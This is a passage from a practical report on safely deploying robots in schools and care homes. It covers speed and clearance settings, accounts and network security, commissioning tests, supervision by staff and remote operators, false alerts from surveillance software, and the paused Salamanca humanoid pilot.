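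The robot's distributor told the Journal that the robot did not have facial recognition, while the student newspaper described the feature as available but not activated. Perhaps the distributor sells it as an extra. An inactive feature may need only a click or an update to start working, so a school should ask for a written list of which features are absent and which are merely off.

Neither article gives the district's reason for leaving weapons detection off, but the risk of false alarms would be a good reason. Education Week (2025) reports that an AI security system in another American district, Robinson, raised alerts for a toy gun at a basketball game, a prop sword from the theatre and a colour guard's rifle. That system was a different product, so its mistakes do not show how often the Santa Fe robot would have been wrong. A false alarm from a mobile robot could be worse, however,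 because the distributor said that the robot could move towards an intruder, which means it might approach a student holding a prop.

Some of the pressure to switch features back on came from staff. The school's lead safety aide told The Demon Tattler that the robot would need facial recognition to be useful to him, so that it could identify suspended students and uninvited visitors. His wish is reasonable given the large campus he has to watch, but someone should be responsible for the decision to leave a feature off, or the next person disappointed by the robot may reverse it. One student said that very few people knew what the robot could do. A notice listing which features are on and off would cost almost nothing.

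### Speed, clearance and no-go zones

*External-collision avoidance*, part of the documentation for Pepper and NAO, describes two distances that can be adjusted on both robots. The first is the smallest gap the robot keeps from any obstacle while moving, 10 cm by default. The second is the distance at which the robot stops when it heads straight for an obstacle at full speed, 40 cm by default. At lower speeds, Pepper gets closer before it stops.

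| Pepper's speed | Gap at which it stops, default settings |
|---|---|
| 0.1 m/s (minimum) | 0.12 m |
| 0.2 m/s | 0.17 m |
| 0.35 m/s (default) | 0.30 m |
| 0.55 m/s (maximum) | 0.40 m |

A child running at 3 m/s covers 0.30 m in a tenth of a second, so these defaults are better at preventing collisions with furniture than with children. The table also shows that if staff lower the speed from 0.35 to 0.1 m/s and change nothing else, the robot will come within 12 cm of a person instead of 30 cm. Slower contact is gentler, but a nervous pupil may care more about the distance, so the school should change both settings.

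The software also corrects bad entries in ways a user might not expect. If someone types a negative number for the smallest gap, the robot sets it to zero. Anyone who enters a distance should therefore read it back from the robot.

These protections work only while a separate navigation program is running. Pepper also has four blind zones between its sensors, and it remembers what was in them for about five seconds. After that, it treats the space as unknown and moves its arms more slowly there. According to the documentation, an arm may still hit something, but the collision would be harmless because the speed is low. The documentation doesn't give a figure for the force. A school could seat pupils in front of the robot, where the sensors cover more.

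Spot's default gap is smaller still, at about 7.5 cm. Boston Dynamics' *How Spot Avoids Obstacles* says an operator can add a cushion of up to 50 cm. It also warns that Spot may fail to detect moving obstacles and may hit people even with obstacle avoidance on.

With a wider cushion, the robot may no longer fit through doorways. A robot of width w that keeps a gap c on each side needs a space of w + 2c. If the corridor robot is 50 cm wide, a 90 cm doorway leaves at most 20 cm on each side. With the gap set to 50 cm, the robot needs 1.5 m, so it can use the empty corridor but has to wait, as it should, if a child and a school bag take up 60 cm by the wall. The school could keep the wide gap in the corridor and end the route before the doorway, with an adult carrying the delivery the last few metres.

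Some speed limits are easier to change than others. The Unitree G1, a 35 kg walking humanoid, can move at up to 2 m/s. According to the *Unitree G1 User Manual* from MYBOTSHOP, Unitree's German distributor, the operator switches between low and high speed by pressing a button on the handset twice. An operator at a school that chooses the low speed could therefore remove the limit by accident, so a limit that only an administrator can change is much better.

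The earlier calculation for a child trapped against a wall gave a maximum speed of 0.16 m/s for the corridor robot. The school might set a limit of 0.1 m/s along the 12 m of pegs and doors, which leaves a margin, and 0.5 m/s on the other 18 m. The trip then takes 156 seconds instead of 60, so someone will eventually ask to raise the limit.

A no-go zone is an area on the robot's map that its software prevents it from entering. 1X has promised such zones for its home humanoid, NEO, but reports differ on what they restrict. *NEO humanoid designed for household use, available for preorder* (Oitzman, 2025) describes places where the robot will never go, while Ynetnews' *NEO* describes places it is not allowed to enter under remote control. If the second description is correct, a bathroom closed to a remote operator may still be open to the robot and its cameras when it works alone, so a care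 home would need to know which one applies.

NEO also has built-in limits. According to Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores*, the company's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, says the robot can't pick up very heavy, hot or sharp things. This would rule out serving hot tea, which probably reduces the risk of scalds in a nursery.

Unlike physical barriers, map zones depend on the robot's estimate of its own position. If that estimate is off by a metre, the zone shifts by a metre too. The school should draw the zone boundary well short of the danger, and stairs need a gate as well.

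### Accounts and passwords

A robot needs at least three levels of access. An administrator can change the settings. Staff can start the robot, choose among approved tasks and see faults. Pupils can only use it. Each adult should have a separate login, so the robot's records show who changed what and the school can remove one person's access when they leave. Anyone, including a pupil, should be able to press the emergency stop without logging in.

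1X's *NEO* advertises that owners can pilot the robot "from anywhere in the world" with a phone app and a virtual-reality device. This may be useful in a private house. In a care home, it would make the manager's phone a remote control for a machine in residents' rooms, and losing the phone would be a safeguarding incident. The home should turn this function off or restrict it to a device that stays in the office.

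Manufacturers often give every unit the same default password. MYBOTSHOP prints the default login for the G1's onboard computer in a manual that anyone can download. The company's software for the robot also includes a web page that can move the robot, use its speaker and show its desktop. Programs like this that wait for network connections are called services. The site should change every default password before the robot joins the network and turn off each service it doesn't need. It can also avoid some services through its choice of model. One version of the G1 can't be programmed and works only from a handset, which may be enough for a school that wants a demonstration robot.

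### The network and the manufacturer's servers

A school should put the robot on its own part of the network, away from pupil records and the guest Wi-Fi. The firewall can then block incoming connections and let the robot contact only the addresses on a list from the supplier. If someone takes control of the robot, they will find it harder to reach anything else. This fails if the robot has its own mobile connection, such as NEO's 5G, because that traffic doesn't pass through the school's firewall. The supplier would have to disable the connection.

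Security researchers have found serious weaknesses in robots for children. Kaspersky, a security company, studied a toy robot that supports video calls. Its *Vulnerabilities in a toy robot permitting snooping. Seriously* reports that outsiders could call any such robot, take over a parent's account and potentially install altered software. A stranger could also have talked to children without their parents' knowledge, according to Securelist, the company's research site. Auditors commissioned by Mozilla Foundation (2025) found "widespread security and privacy weaknesses" across ten popular smart toys. Because these were all consumer toys, the results apply to the sort of robot a teacher might buy with the class budget but may not apply to a hospital delivery robot.

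A site can't repair faults in a manufacturer's software, but it can install the manufacturer's fix, or disconnect the robot if there is none. Feng and colleagues argue that makers of AI-driven robots often add security late, and that a fault in the update or data services can affect the robot's movements.

Robots also automatically send the manufacturer data about their condition and use, called telemetry. It may cover only the battery and error codes, which help with repairs, but it can also include maps, sound or video. The site should find out what the robot sends, where the data goes, how long the company keeps it and whether the company trains AI models on it. Drobnjak and colleagues note that EU law requires a data protection impact assessment when data processing is likely to be high-risk, and a robot with a camera among children probably needs one.

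Refusing to share data may make the robot worse. "If we don't have your data, we can't improve the product," Børnich told an interviewer, as quoted by Ynetnews. He presents privacy as a sliding scale, on which owners who share more data get a more capable robot. Householders can make that choice for themselves, but a care home manager would be making it for residents, some of whom cannot consent.

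### What British and EU law require

In Britain, the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022 has banned shared default passwords on consumer devices since 29 April 2024. Each device must have its own password or let the user choose one. The manufacturer must also publish a contact for reporting security problems and state the minimum period for which it will supply security updates. The rules cover products sold to consumers and identical models sold to organisations. Robots sold only to hospitals or schools, and old robots in storage, may fall outside them.

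The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is broader, because it covers most connected products, whoever buys them. It came into force on 10 December 2024 and applies in stages:

- From 11 September 2026, manufacturers must report security flaws that attackers are exploiting, and severe security incidents. They have 24 hours to send the authorities a first warning.
- From 11 December 2027, new products must have secure default settings. Manufacturers must fix flaws throughout a support period that is normally at least five years.

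Where technically feasible, manufacturers must also supply security updates separately from new functions. Schools could then accept a fix without accepting new behaviour. But the main requirements do not cover a robot that went on the market before December 2027 unless someone substantially modifies it later, so a school buying now should ask for the same terms in the contract.

Both laws place duties on the companies that make and sell the products, so neither stops a school from replacing a good unique password with the school's name.

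### A commissioning test for the corridor robot

Adults should run the commissioning test after school, with no children in the building and the robot carrying its full load. A member of the school's staff should operate the robot using an ordinary staff login, because the supplier's engineer may have a service account with different limits.

| Check | Method | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Time the robot over 2 m beside the pegs and 5 m elsewhere, five runs each | At least 20 seconds beside the pegs and 10 seconds elsewhere, every time |
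| Detecting a child | At 0.5 m/s, send it towards a child-sized dummy standing up, the dummy lying down, and a padded arm sticking out from the wall, 20 runs each | Stops without contact in all 60 runs |
| Contact force | At 0.1 m/s, let it run into a spring-mounted force gauge fixed to the wall | Never above 100 N |
| Emergency stop | On the most slippery floor of the route, each supervising adult presses the button as the robot crosses a line at 0.5 m/s, then releases the brakes and pushes it away | Stops within 0.4 m of the line; the adult moves it within 10 seconds, without help |
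| No-go zone | With the gate open, order it into the infants' wing from three starting points | Refuses, or stops before the line, every time |
| Accounts | Try to change the speed, a zone and the update setting from staff and pupil logins; try the factory password | Every attempt fails |
| Connection | Switch off the Wi-Fi during a run; later, read a day of the firewall's records | Stops or keeps to its limits; contacts only the listed addresses |
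| Restart | Restart it normally, then after a flat battery, and compare each setting with the written record | Nothing has changed |

The school chose these criteria for its own corridor, and no standard contains them. The contact formula predicts a peak of about 63 N at 0.1 m/s, so a reading near 100 N would suggest a hard bumper or motors that keep pushing after contact. The 0.4 m in the stop test allows for an adult who presses slightly late.

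Only 20 of the 60 runs test any one position, so a robot that missed a dummy on the floor one time in seven would still have nearly a 5% chance of passing all 20 floor runs. If the robot will work near toddlers, who spend much of their time on the floor, the school should do more runs in that position. The runs also don't test whether the robot can detect someone darting out of a doorway, so even a robot that passes should stay out of the corridor when classes change.

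A single failure should keep the robot out of use until the supplier has fixed the cause and the school has repeated the whole test, because fixing one problem can create another.

### How settings disappear

A software update can change how staff stop the robot in an emergency. In version 1.0.2 of the G1's software, the operator presses L1 and A on the handset. In version 1.0.4 the combination is L2 and B, and MYBOTSHOP lists no function for the old one. A teacher who learned the old combination could press it after the update while the robot keeps walking, and a printed card on the classroom wall would also be out of date. In both versions, a successful stop makes the robot sink slowly to the ground, so people nearby still need to move back.

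Updates can also add abilities. Oitzman reports that 1X promises NEO will gain abilities with every software update. This is a selling point in a home, but in a care home an update may make the manager's assessment of the robot out of date.

Refusing all updates leaves known security flaws open. A sensible compromise is to install urgent security fixes within days and hold back new functions until a school holiday. After a security fix, staff can repeat the checks on speed, zones, the emergency stop, accounts and restarting, which should take less than an hour. New functions need the full test. This schedule works only if the supplier lets customers postpone updates, so the school has to ask about that before it buys. A talking robot needs a further check, because the company behind its foundation model can change the model without installing anything on the robot. Staff could ask the robot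 the same 20 questions every month and compare the answers.

Aldebaran's *Safety / Advanced Operations* states that a factory reset returns Pepper to its original settings and removes the user's data. This is useful before selling the robot, but someone who resets it to fix a frozen screen will also erase the school's configuration. A robot may come back from repair with its factory settings, or the repairer may send a different robot. Pressing Pepper's emergency stop halts it without saving data, according to Aldebaran's *PEPPER*, so staff should check the settings after every use of the stop. The G1's handset loses changes to its sound and vibration settings at shutdown unless the user holds down a particular button.

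Staff turnover can cause a reset as well. If the one teacher who understands the robot leaves in July and nobody else has the administrator's password, her successor won't be able to log in in September. He or she may then find the reset instructions online and restore the defaults. Without anyone being careless, the robot is back to full speed with no closed areas.

A written record prevents much of this. It should list each setting, its value, the factory default, the reason for the change, the software version and the date. The reason matters most, because without a note such as "a child could be trapped against the pegs", a new caretaker may take "0.1 m/s" for a mistake. Two people should hold administrator access, and a paper copy of the record should stay with the robot.

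A manufacturer's support can also change or end. Pepper's support pages are now split between Aldebaran and Maxtronics, so a school's old bookmark may no longer work. If a company closes, security fixes stop, and any zones, accounts or speech filters on its servers may be lost. Warnings can change as well, since Unitree reserves the right to revise its terms without notice. A site should save its own copy of the manual and disconnect the robot from the internet for an hour to see what still works without the manufacturer.

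### Default and configured robots compared

No published study appears to have compared the same robot under factory settings and under a site's own settings around children or vulnerable adults. The crash tests and simulations support lowering the speed near such people, but they don't show whether a real school keeps the speed low. Manufacturers' documents show only that the settings exist. Santa Fe did not compare how many alarms its robot raised with weapons detection on and off.

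Injuries are probably too rare for a simple comparison of default and safer settings to work. Suppose a robot with default settings injured someone once in 1,000 days of use, and good configuration halved that rate. Ten schools with one robot each would use them for a total of about 1,900 days in a year. They could expect about two injuries with the default settings and one with the better settings, a difference that chance could easily produce. Researchers could instead count near misses, such as a robot stopping within 20 cm of a child. Few ethics committees would let them test the riskier settings around pupils, so adults would have to act out the encounters.

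A survey would be cheaper and could start now. Researchers could visit 50 schools and care homes one year after their robots were commissioned and compare each robot's settings with the written record. If half of the speed limits had reverted to the default, schools would need to know before relying on such limits.

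## Supervision by staff, remote operators and automatic alerts

If a speed limit reverts to its default or a sensor misses a child, a person may still be able to prevent harm. That person could be an adult in the room, a remote operator watching through the robot's cameras, or a staff member who receives an automatic alert. Each must notice the problem, understand it, decide what to do and act, often in very little time.

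### An adult in the corridor

An adult near the robot can see things its sensors can't, such as a queue of six-year-olds behind a classroom door. But people are slow to react. An adult who has a finger on a button and is waiting for a signal needs about a quarter of a second to press it. Drivers typically need one to one and a half seconds to brake for something unexpected, because they first have to work out what they are seeing. A teacher who looks up and sees the robot heading for a child is in much the same position as the driver, and may also have to walk to the button.

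| Supervising adult | Time before the button is pressed | Distance the corridor robot travels at 0.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for a signal, finger on the button | 0.25 s | 0.13 m |
| Surprised, hand on the button | 1.5 s | 0.75 m |
| Surprised, 3 m from the button | 3.5 s | 1.75 m |
| As above, after 10 s helping another pupil | 13.5 s | 6.75 m |

Braking adds about 0.13 m to each distance. The commissioning test allows 0.4 m in total, which leaves the adult about half a second to react. An adult who is waiting for the robot to cross a line can react that quickly, but probably not while also settling an argument. Wearing a wireless stop button on a lanyard removes the walk to the button and saves a metre, provided the robot also stops if it loses the button's signal.

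An adult could not stop the robot in time if a child ran out of a doorway just ahead of it, so the adult has to act earlier, by holding the door or parking the robot before the bell rings. Lower speeds also help. At the 0.1 m/s limit beside the coat pegs, the robot travels only 0.15 m while a surprised adult reacts.

People are also poor at watching for rare events, and they usually get worse within the first half hour. If a robot makes 20 deliveries each working day and needs stopping once a month, its supervisor watches about 400 uneventful trips for each one that needs intervention.

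One solution is to ask for a supervisor's attention only at a known moment. In *Do Mistakes Matter?*, Wald, Puthuveetil and Erickson (2024) tested a robot that wipes a person's lower leg with a washcloth. Before the arm moved, a researcher checked the software's estimate of the leg's position and corrected it if necessary. This kind of check doesn't depend on fast reactions, but it can't catch a fault that develops later. In one of the study's planned errors, the arm reached too far and pressed down on the participant's leg, and the experimenters had to stop the robot.

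### Children who block and hit robots

An adult may also have to stop children from abusing the robot, to protect both the robot and the children. In a Japanese shopping mall, some children insulted a robot, repeatedly blocked its path and sometimes kicked and punched it. Over 13 days, researchers interviewed 23 of the children who had behaved worst, aged 5 to 9. Most had been curious about how the robot would react or had enjoyed abusing it, and they saw it as human-like. About half believed it could perceive what they were doing. The interviews don't show how common such behaviour is, because the researchers selected children who had already abused the robot.

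Other work found that a robot has difficulty talking children out of this behaviour, so its developers programmed it to escape by moving towards nearby adults. This could work well in a busy mall, but a school corridor may have no adults in it during lessons. A 40 kg robot would also have to get past the children around it, so the force and speed limits would still have to apply during an escape.

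Stopping is safer, but it may reward a child who blocks the robot to see it stop. Shelly's developers found that children abused the robotic tortoise less, without losing interest, when it retreated into its shell for the right length of time. A school could satisfy some of the curiosity in advance by letting each class see, with a teacher present, what its robot does when blocked.

### Why pupils and residents cannot supervise the robot

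Anyone should be able to press the emergency stop, but a school should not rely on pupils to recognise that the robot is wrong. Vollmer, Read and colleagues (2018), in *Children conform, adults resist*, tested whether people go along with robots that give obviously wrong answers. They adapted a well-known experiment by the psychologist Solomon Asch, in which people say which of three lines matches a fourth:

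1. The participant sat at a table with three small humanoid robots, named Snap, Crackle and Pop.
2. A screen showed the lines, and each robot gave its answer aloud. The participant answered last.
3. In 12 of the 18 rounds, all three robots gave the same wrong answer.
4. Other participants did the task alone, which showed how many mistakes people make without any pressure.

The 43 children were aged 7 to 9 and came from one English primary school. Those who sat with the robots made significantly more mistakes than those working alone, but only in the rounds where the robots were wrong. In those rounds, 74% of the children's wrong answers matched the robots'. That figure is a share of wrong answers, not of children, and about half would have matched by chance because each round had two wrong lines to choose from.

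The 60 adults behaved differently. They were less accurate when three human actors gave wrong answers, but three robots giving wrong answers had no significant effect. An earlier experiment also found that adults did not conform to four robots. A teacher may therefore find it easier than a pupil to contradict a robot.

Vollmer and colleagues acknowledge that their samples were small and that they had no group of children facing human actors, so they can't tell whether robots influence children more or less than classmates do. The children may also have been deferring to the adult who had introduced the robots. That would matter just as much in a school, where a teacher introduces the robot. A single classroom robot probably exerts less pressure than three that agree. Asch found that conformity fell sharply when one member of the group disagreed.

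Older people's memories may be a weak check too. In *Who Should I Believe?*, Wang, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues (2025) showed 176 adults a video in which a health robot announced that it was 4 p.m. and time for the user's medication. The user remembered the time as 5 p.m. When participants were asked what they would do in the user's place, 113 chose the robot's time and 53 chose the remembered one, so 68% of those who chose between the two times followed the robot.

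In half of the videos, the robot explained its answer and showed its records. This didn't significantly change people's decisions, but it changed whom they blamed. Without the explanation, 50% thought the most likely cause was the user, for example through a faulty memory, and 5% thought someone else had changed the robot's information. With the explanation, the figures were 22% and 35%. Many people followed the robot even when they suspected a fault or interference. The participants were 41 on average and were judging a fictional case online. It seems that even people who aren't confused can doubt their own memory when a robot contradicts it, and a care home resident with dementia is even less able to check the robot's answer.

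Wald and colleagues tested a feeding robot with nine people at an independent living facility, whose median age was 83. After three normal attempts, the robot made deliberate errors, such as tilting the spoon so that food fell on the person or catching the bowl and flinging food at them. The older group's trust didn't change significantly, while trust fell among ten younger adults. With only nine older participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate change. But the older participants, none of whom had used a robot before, were more likely than the younger adults to judge it on cost, ethics or whether they found the idea acceptable. A resident's satisfaction with the robot may therefore be a poor indication of whether it is working properly.

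### Adults who follow a faulty robot

Staff are better supervisors than pupils or residents, but they can also trust a robot too much. The best-known evidence is a Georgia Tech experiment that Paul Robinette and colleagues published in 2016 as *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*. The 42 volunteers were mostly college students, according to Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016). A robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" led each of them to a conference room, in some cases after going into the wrong room and driving in circles. The researchers then filled the corridor with artificial smoke, which set off the alarm.

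In the main experiment, a robot pointed volunteers to an exit at the back of the building, although they had come in through a different door, which had exit signs. All 26 followed the robot, including the half who had seen it perform badly a few minutes earlier. In further trials, some people followed it towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

The volunteers weren't necessarily foolish, since the robot's label suggested it was built for emergencies and they couldn't have known that the back exit was a worse choice. The researchers thought the volunteers might have seen the robot as an authority figure under time pressure. A delivery robot carrying milk cartons may have much less authority.

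Alan Wagner, who worked on that experiment, later got different results in a simulation. In *Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies*, Nayyar and Wagner (2020) recruited 480 people online to walk through a virtual office and gave them 40 seconds to escape after an alarm. In some versions the robot had earlier led them in a figure of eight, and in some a crowd ran the opposite way. One kind of robot led people to the exit, while another stood still and pointed towards the next robot.

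| Robot and crowd | Followed a robot with no earlier mistake | Followed a robot after a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Leading robot, no crowd | 75% | 60% |
| Leading robot, crowd going the other way | 45% | 12% |
| Pointing robot, no crowd | 27% | 19% |
| Pointing robot, crowd going the other way | 2% | 3% |

Mistakes clearly made people less willing to follow the guide robot here, and other people's behaviour had an even greater effect. *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (2023) also found that most people in a simulation followed the crowd. But people in a computer simulation aren't in danger, and Wagner (2021), in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, warns that laboratory and simulated results may not apply to a real emergency. Wagner also cites another team's physical experiment in which only about 12% of people followed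 the robot's guidance. The evidence therefore doesn't support a general claim that adults obey robots.

Because of the crowd effect, a class will probably follow a teacher who confidently leads it in the right direction, even if a robot blocks a fire exit or heads the wrong way. None of these experiments involved young children, however, so a school should include the robot in a fire drill. The simplest rule is that the robot stops at the side of the corridor when the alarm sounds and nobody follows the robot's directions.

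### Remote operators

Teleoperation, the control of a robot by a person at a distance, lets one operator help several sites. The operator can free a stuck robot or take over a task that the software can't manage. But they can only notice what the cameras and microphones pick up, and they may not know that a quiet child is about to panic.

The connection also adds delay. If the video and the command together take half a second, the corridor robot travels another 0.25 m before it responds. With a surprised operator who needs 1.5 seconds to react, the robot would travel about 1 m before it started braking. If the connection fails, the robot has to stop by itself.

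An operator who covers several robots may also be busy when one of them needs help. Suppose one person looks after ten robots, and each needs two minutes of attention an hour at random times. Nine of the robots take up 18 minutes of the operator's hour, so when the tenth needs help, there is about a 30% chance that the operator is busy. A supplier that promises "24-hour human oversight" should state how many robots each operator covers and how long a site waits for an answer at the busiest time.

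The cameras that let a remote operator help a resident can also show the resident getting dressed. Microphones may pick up a conversation with a doctor, or a visitor who doesn't know anyone else is listening. People in the room can't always tell from a robot's behaviour whether someone is controlling it, as a hidden researcher did in the Georgia Tech experiment. A child may therefore tell a robot a secret without knowing that a stranger, perhaps in another country, is listening.

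Wagner describes a more appealing use, in which an emergency operator takes control of a robot already in a school and sends pictures to police and firefighters. This could save lives in a fire. It would also create permanent remote access to the school's cameras, and someone would have to decide what counts as an emergency.

A site can limit this access without giving up remote help. Staff could approve each session before the camera turns on, and a light on the robot could show when someone is connected. The supplier could keep a record of who connected, when and why. In bedrooms and bathrooms, staff should deal with faults in person. Operators who can see or talk to children should go through the same background checks as other adults with that kind of access. These checks may be hard to arrange if the supplier uses a contractor abroad, and a school that can't arrange them should do without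 remote operators.

Recordings also need protection after the session. According to Newsday, reporters investigating school monitoring software were accidentally given access to almost 3,500 sensitive student documents after requesting public records. The documents had no password or firewall, so anyone with the link could read them. Video from a bedroom would be far more intrusive than these text documents.

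### Alerts about what pupils write

Automatic alerts, like those planned for Salamanca's talking robot, are meant to allow supervision without someone watching all day. The largest body of experience with such alerts comes from software that scans pupils' school accounts for signs of self-harm, violence or abuse. About 1,500 American school districts use one such product, Gaggle, according to *Why does my boyfriend hit me?* (Bryan and Lurye, 2025).

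Gaggle alerted the school district in Lawrence, Kansas, to more than 1,200 incidents in ten months, according to an Associated Press analysis reported in *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025). School officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be nonissues, including more than 200 false alarms triggered by homework. If each nonissue took 15 minutes to check, staff spent about 200 hours on them, or five working weeks for one person.

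According to the AI Incident Database, Gaggle says trained safety professionals check for false positives before it reports anything to a school. A lawsuit by Lawrence students alleges that outside contractors do this work. If the reviews happened as described, a person had already checked the alerts that turned out to be nonissues and let them through. A reviewer who doesn't know the pupil or the assignment may have little basis for dismissing an alert, and a remote operator would have the same difficulty.

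Alert rates vary widely between districts. In Vancouver, Washington, nearly 2,200 students, about 10% of the district's enrolment, were the subject of an alert in one year, according to Value the Markets' *Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence*. At the district's arts school, the figure was about one student in four. The safety programme in Polk County, Florida, received nearly 500 alerts over four years in a district of more than 100,000 students, or roughly one alert a year for every 800 students. Differences between the students are unlikely to explain an 80-fold gap. The Polk figure probably counts only alerts serious enough to reach the safety programme. A supplier's count of alerts is therefore hard to interpret unless the supplier also explains what triggers an alert and who receives it.

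A fast alert can still lead to a bad decision. A student in West Palm Beach told Lurye that two pupils who had typed and deleted a threat against a teacher "were taken away like five minutes later". In a school chat in Tennessee, a 13-year-old made an offensive joke about killing Mexicans. Police arrested her the same morning, and her family says officers strip-searched her and that she spent the night in a cell. Gaggle's chief executive said the school had not used the software as intended and should have treated the joke as a teachable moment. But a Tennessee law requires schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately, which leaves staff little discretion.

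In Polk County, the alerts led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations, about one for every seven alerts. Some of these hospitalisations may have prevented a suicide. A lawyer quoted by Lurye said many children remember such examinations as traumatic, so even a correct alert can cause harm if the response is too severe.

Schools also report benefits. Lawrence officials say Gaggle detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence, and a counsellor in Vancouver welcomed the chance to meet students she might not otherwise have met. Gaggle claims to have saved 5,790 lives between 2018 and 2023. The EFF, an American digital rights group, calls the company's own measures behind this figure "shaky". Companies rarely publish their false-alarm rates, and a count of alerts can't show how many children in trouble the software missed.

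### A cancelled gun alert in Baltimore County

Cancelling a false alert may not stop the response to it. In October 2025, camera software at a high school in Baltimore County, Maryland, identified a student's bag of crisps as a gun. Staff looked at the footage, recognised the bag and cancelled the alert within about two minutes, but armed police still came, according to Bureau of AI's *Canceled AI Gun Alert Still Brought Armed Police*.

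*School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026) reports on a lawsuit that four students later filed. According to the complaint, the school cancelled the alert more than ten minutes before police arrived, but the officers had not seen the cancellation. The complaint describes eight officers, several with guns drawn, who forced the boys to their knees, handcuffed them and searched them. An education inspector general found a failure in how the school delegated authority, and also found that the principal had apparently never been trained on the system.

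Better image recognition would have prevented this alert, but the same failure could follow any false alarm. A cancellation has to reach everyone who received the alert, and someone has to confirm that they have all seen it. A school could test this with a practice alert during the holidays, including the call to the police if that is part of its real procedure.

Schools can also switch off an alert system that raises too many false alarms. TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026) reports that Hempfield Area High School had agreed to help train the detector but switched it off because it kept mistaking everyday items for guns.

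### From school accounts to robots

Software that monitors pupils' school accounts is a useful guide to what happens after an alert, because a robot's alerts would go to the same busy staff. It is a poorer guide to how accurate the robot would be, because a robot may mishear a child, whereas a counsellor can read the whole of a written conversation. A robot may also pick up the voices of visitors and younger children who have no school account.

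False alarms are likely to be a serious problem for robots because real emergencies are rare. Suppose a robot has 500 encounters with children a day, or 10,000 in a month of 20 school days, and one of those 10,000 requires an adult. If its software wrongly flags one harmless encounter in 100, staff receive about 100 false alarms for each real one. If it wrongly flags one in 1,000, they receive about ten. To match the Lawrence ratio of about two false alarms to each real concern, the software could wrongly flag only two of the 10,000 encounters.

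Staff also have much less time to respond when a robot is moving. Five minutes is a quick response to a written threat, but the corridor robot can travel 150 m in that time. If a child is trapped against a locker, the alert has to go to someone nearby, and the robot has to stop without waiting for an answer. Alerts are better suited to problems that develop over hours or days, such as a resident who has stopped going to lunch since the robot arrived.

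Care homes also have too few people to respond at night. If two carers are on duty and each is occupied with a resident 60% of the time, both will be busy for 36% of alerts. The share would be higher if they often work together, as they must to lift someone safely. This calculation also assumes that alerts arrive at random, but they probably cluster at busy times, when several residents wake early and want to get up. Before a care home counts alerts as a layer of safety, it should record for a few weeks how long staff currently take to reach residents who call them. A robot that adds ten false alarms a night could delay the response to a real fall.

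More monitoring can do harm even if every alert is correct. Newton and Newton cite the concern that constant monitoring by a classroom robot amounts to "psychological imprisonment", although other researchers consider it an added benefit. Pupils who know that a robot reports everything may stop telling it anything. A site should therefore choose a short list of reasons for an alert, explain them to pupils and residents, and review each month how many alerts led to useful help.

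### Constant presence and the robot's purpose

There is a strong case for keeping an adult beside the robot at all times, because children may go along with a wrong answer, residents may not report a fault, and alerts may arrive late or not at all. An adult in the room can also comfort a frightened child and move a robot off someone's foot, which neither a remote operator nor an alert can do.

One objection to constant supervision is that it removes the reason for buying the robot. A benefit that Newton and Newton describe is that a robot can answer one group's questions while the teacher helps another. The objection is almost unanswerable for the corridor robot, whose 30 m trip takes 156 seconds with the lower speed limit beside the pegs. An adult can walk that distance in a little over 20 seconds, so a member of staff who escorts every delivery would save about two minutes per trip by carrying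 it instead.

An adult's presence can also undo a benefit that depends on privacy. Some pupils are too anxious to practise a foreign language with a teacher or classmate but will speak to a robot. If the teacher stands beside them, the anxiety may come back. It is probably better for the teacher to sit with another group across the room, within sight of the pupil, as long as the teacher glances over regularly and the robot can't move or touch anyone.

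The amount of supervision should therefore depend on what could go wrong and how fast.

| Use | Reasonable supervision |
|---|---|
| Corridor robot while classes are in lessons | No escort; one named adult close enough to reach it within a minute |
| Corridor robot while classes change rooms | None needed, because the robot stays parked |
| Seated talking robot with a small group | Teacher in the same room; children outside the reach of its arms |
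| Talking robot with a distressed child | Trained adult with the child throughout, as an aide could be in RESET's calming room |
| Robot that feeds or washes someone | Carer within arm's reach, with a hand free for the stop button |
| Walking humanoid | Trained adult throughout and people outside its falling distance, because pressing stop may make it fall |

No study has compared different levels of supervision for the same robot, so these recommendations are judgements. A school could reasonably start with an adult beside the robot during every use, then supervise less closely after several weeks without a problem. A care home shouldn't relax its supervision of a feeding robot, because someone could choke even after months without a problem.

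Any of these arrangements can fail if staff are absent. If the named adult is ill and nobody has taken over, the robot should stay on its charger. The robot's software can enforce this by requiring a staff member to log in at the start of each session and to confirm every half hour that they are still there. Someone may eventually confirm from the staff room out of habit, so the confirmation button should be in the room with the robot.

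## Who approves a robot, and the Salamanca case

The decision to allow a robot into a school may rest with the head teacher, the governors or an elected board, and in a care home it usually rests with the manager or the owner. Refusing the robot removes every hazard it would have brought, including unforeseen ones, and doesn't depend on sensors or quick reactions. But approvers often decide before the supplier has built the robot, so they can judge only a description of it. The school district in Salamanca, New York, was in this position in 2026.

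### From board vote to pause

Salamanca is a small city on a reservation of the Seneca Nation. *Rural NY School District Will Be One of First* (Manno, 2026), the article that broke the story, reports that the city's school district has about 1,300 students, of whom 32% identify as American Indian or Alaska Native and 79% are economically disadvantaged. The district's partnership with Realbotix began after a former colleague of the superintendent, Mark Beehler, met an investor at a dinner. In June 2026 the school board approved $57,590 for a seated humanoid, Sally, and an avatar of it that students could talk to on their laptops. The list price of the robot alone starts at $95,000, but the company's chief executive, Andrew Kiguel, said the district was getting a discount.

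Realbotix announced the pilot in a press release in June. The district made its own announcement in July and paused the plan two weeks later:

- On 10 July the district announced the pilot, according to Post Journal's *Salamanca pauses use of educational robot* (2026). Manno's article followed four days later.
- On 20 July Beehler defended the plan in WKBW's *Salamanca Superintendent sets the record straight on AI-powered robot* (2026). He said that the robot would start in one classroom in August, and that only teachers and students in the last two years of high school would have the software.
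- On 21 July he gave the board a presentation on student safety. State education officials met the district in the same week.
- On 24 July the state education commissioner, Betty Rosa, wrote to Beehler that her department was still concerned about the effect of a humanoid in a classroom. Hours later the district put the project on hold, as reported by Manno (2026), in *Western New York School District Hits Pause on Robot Teacher Amid Scrutiny*.

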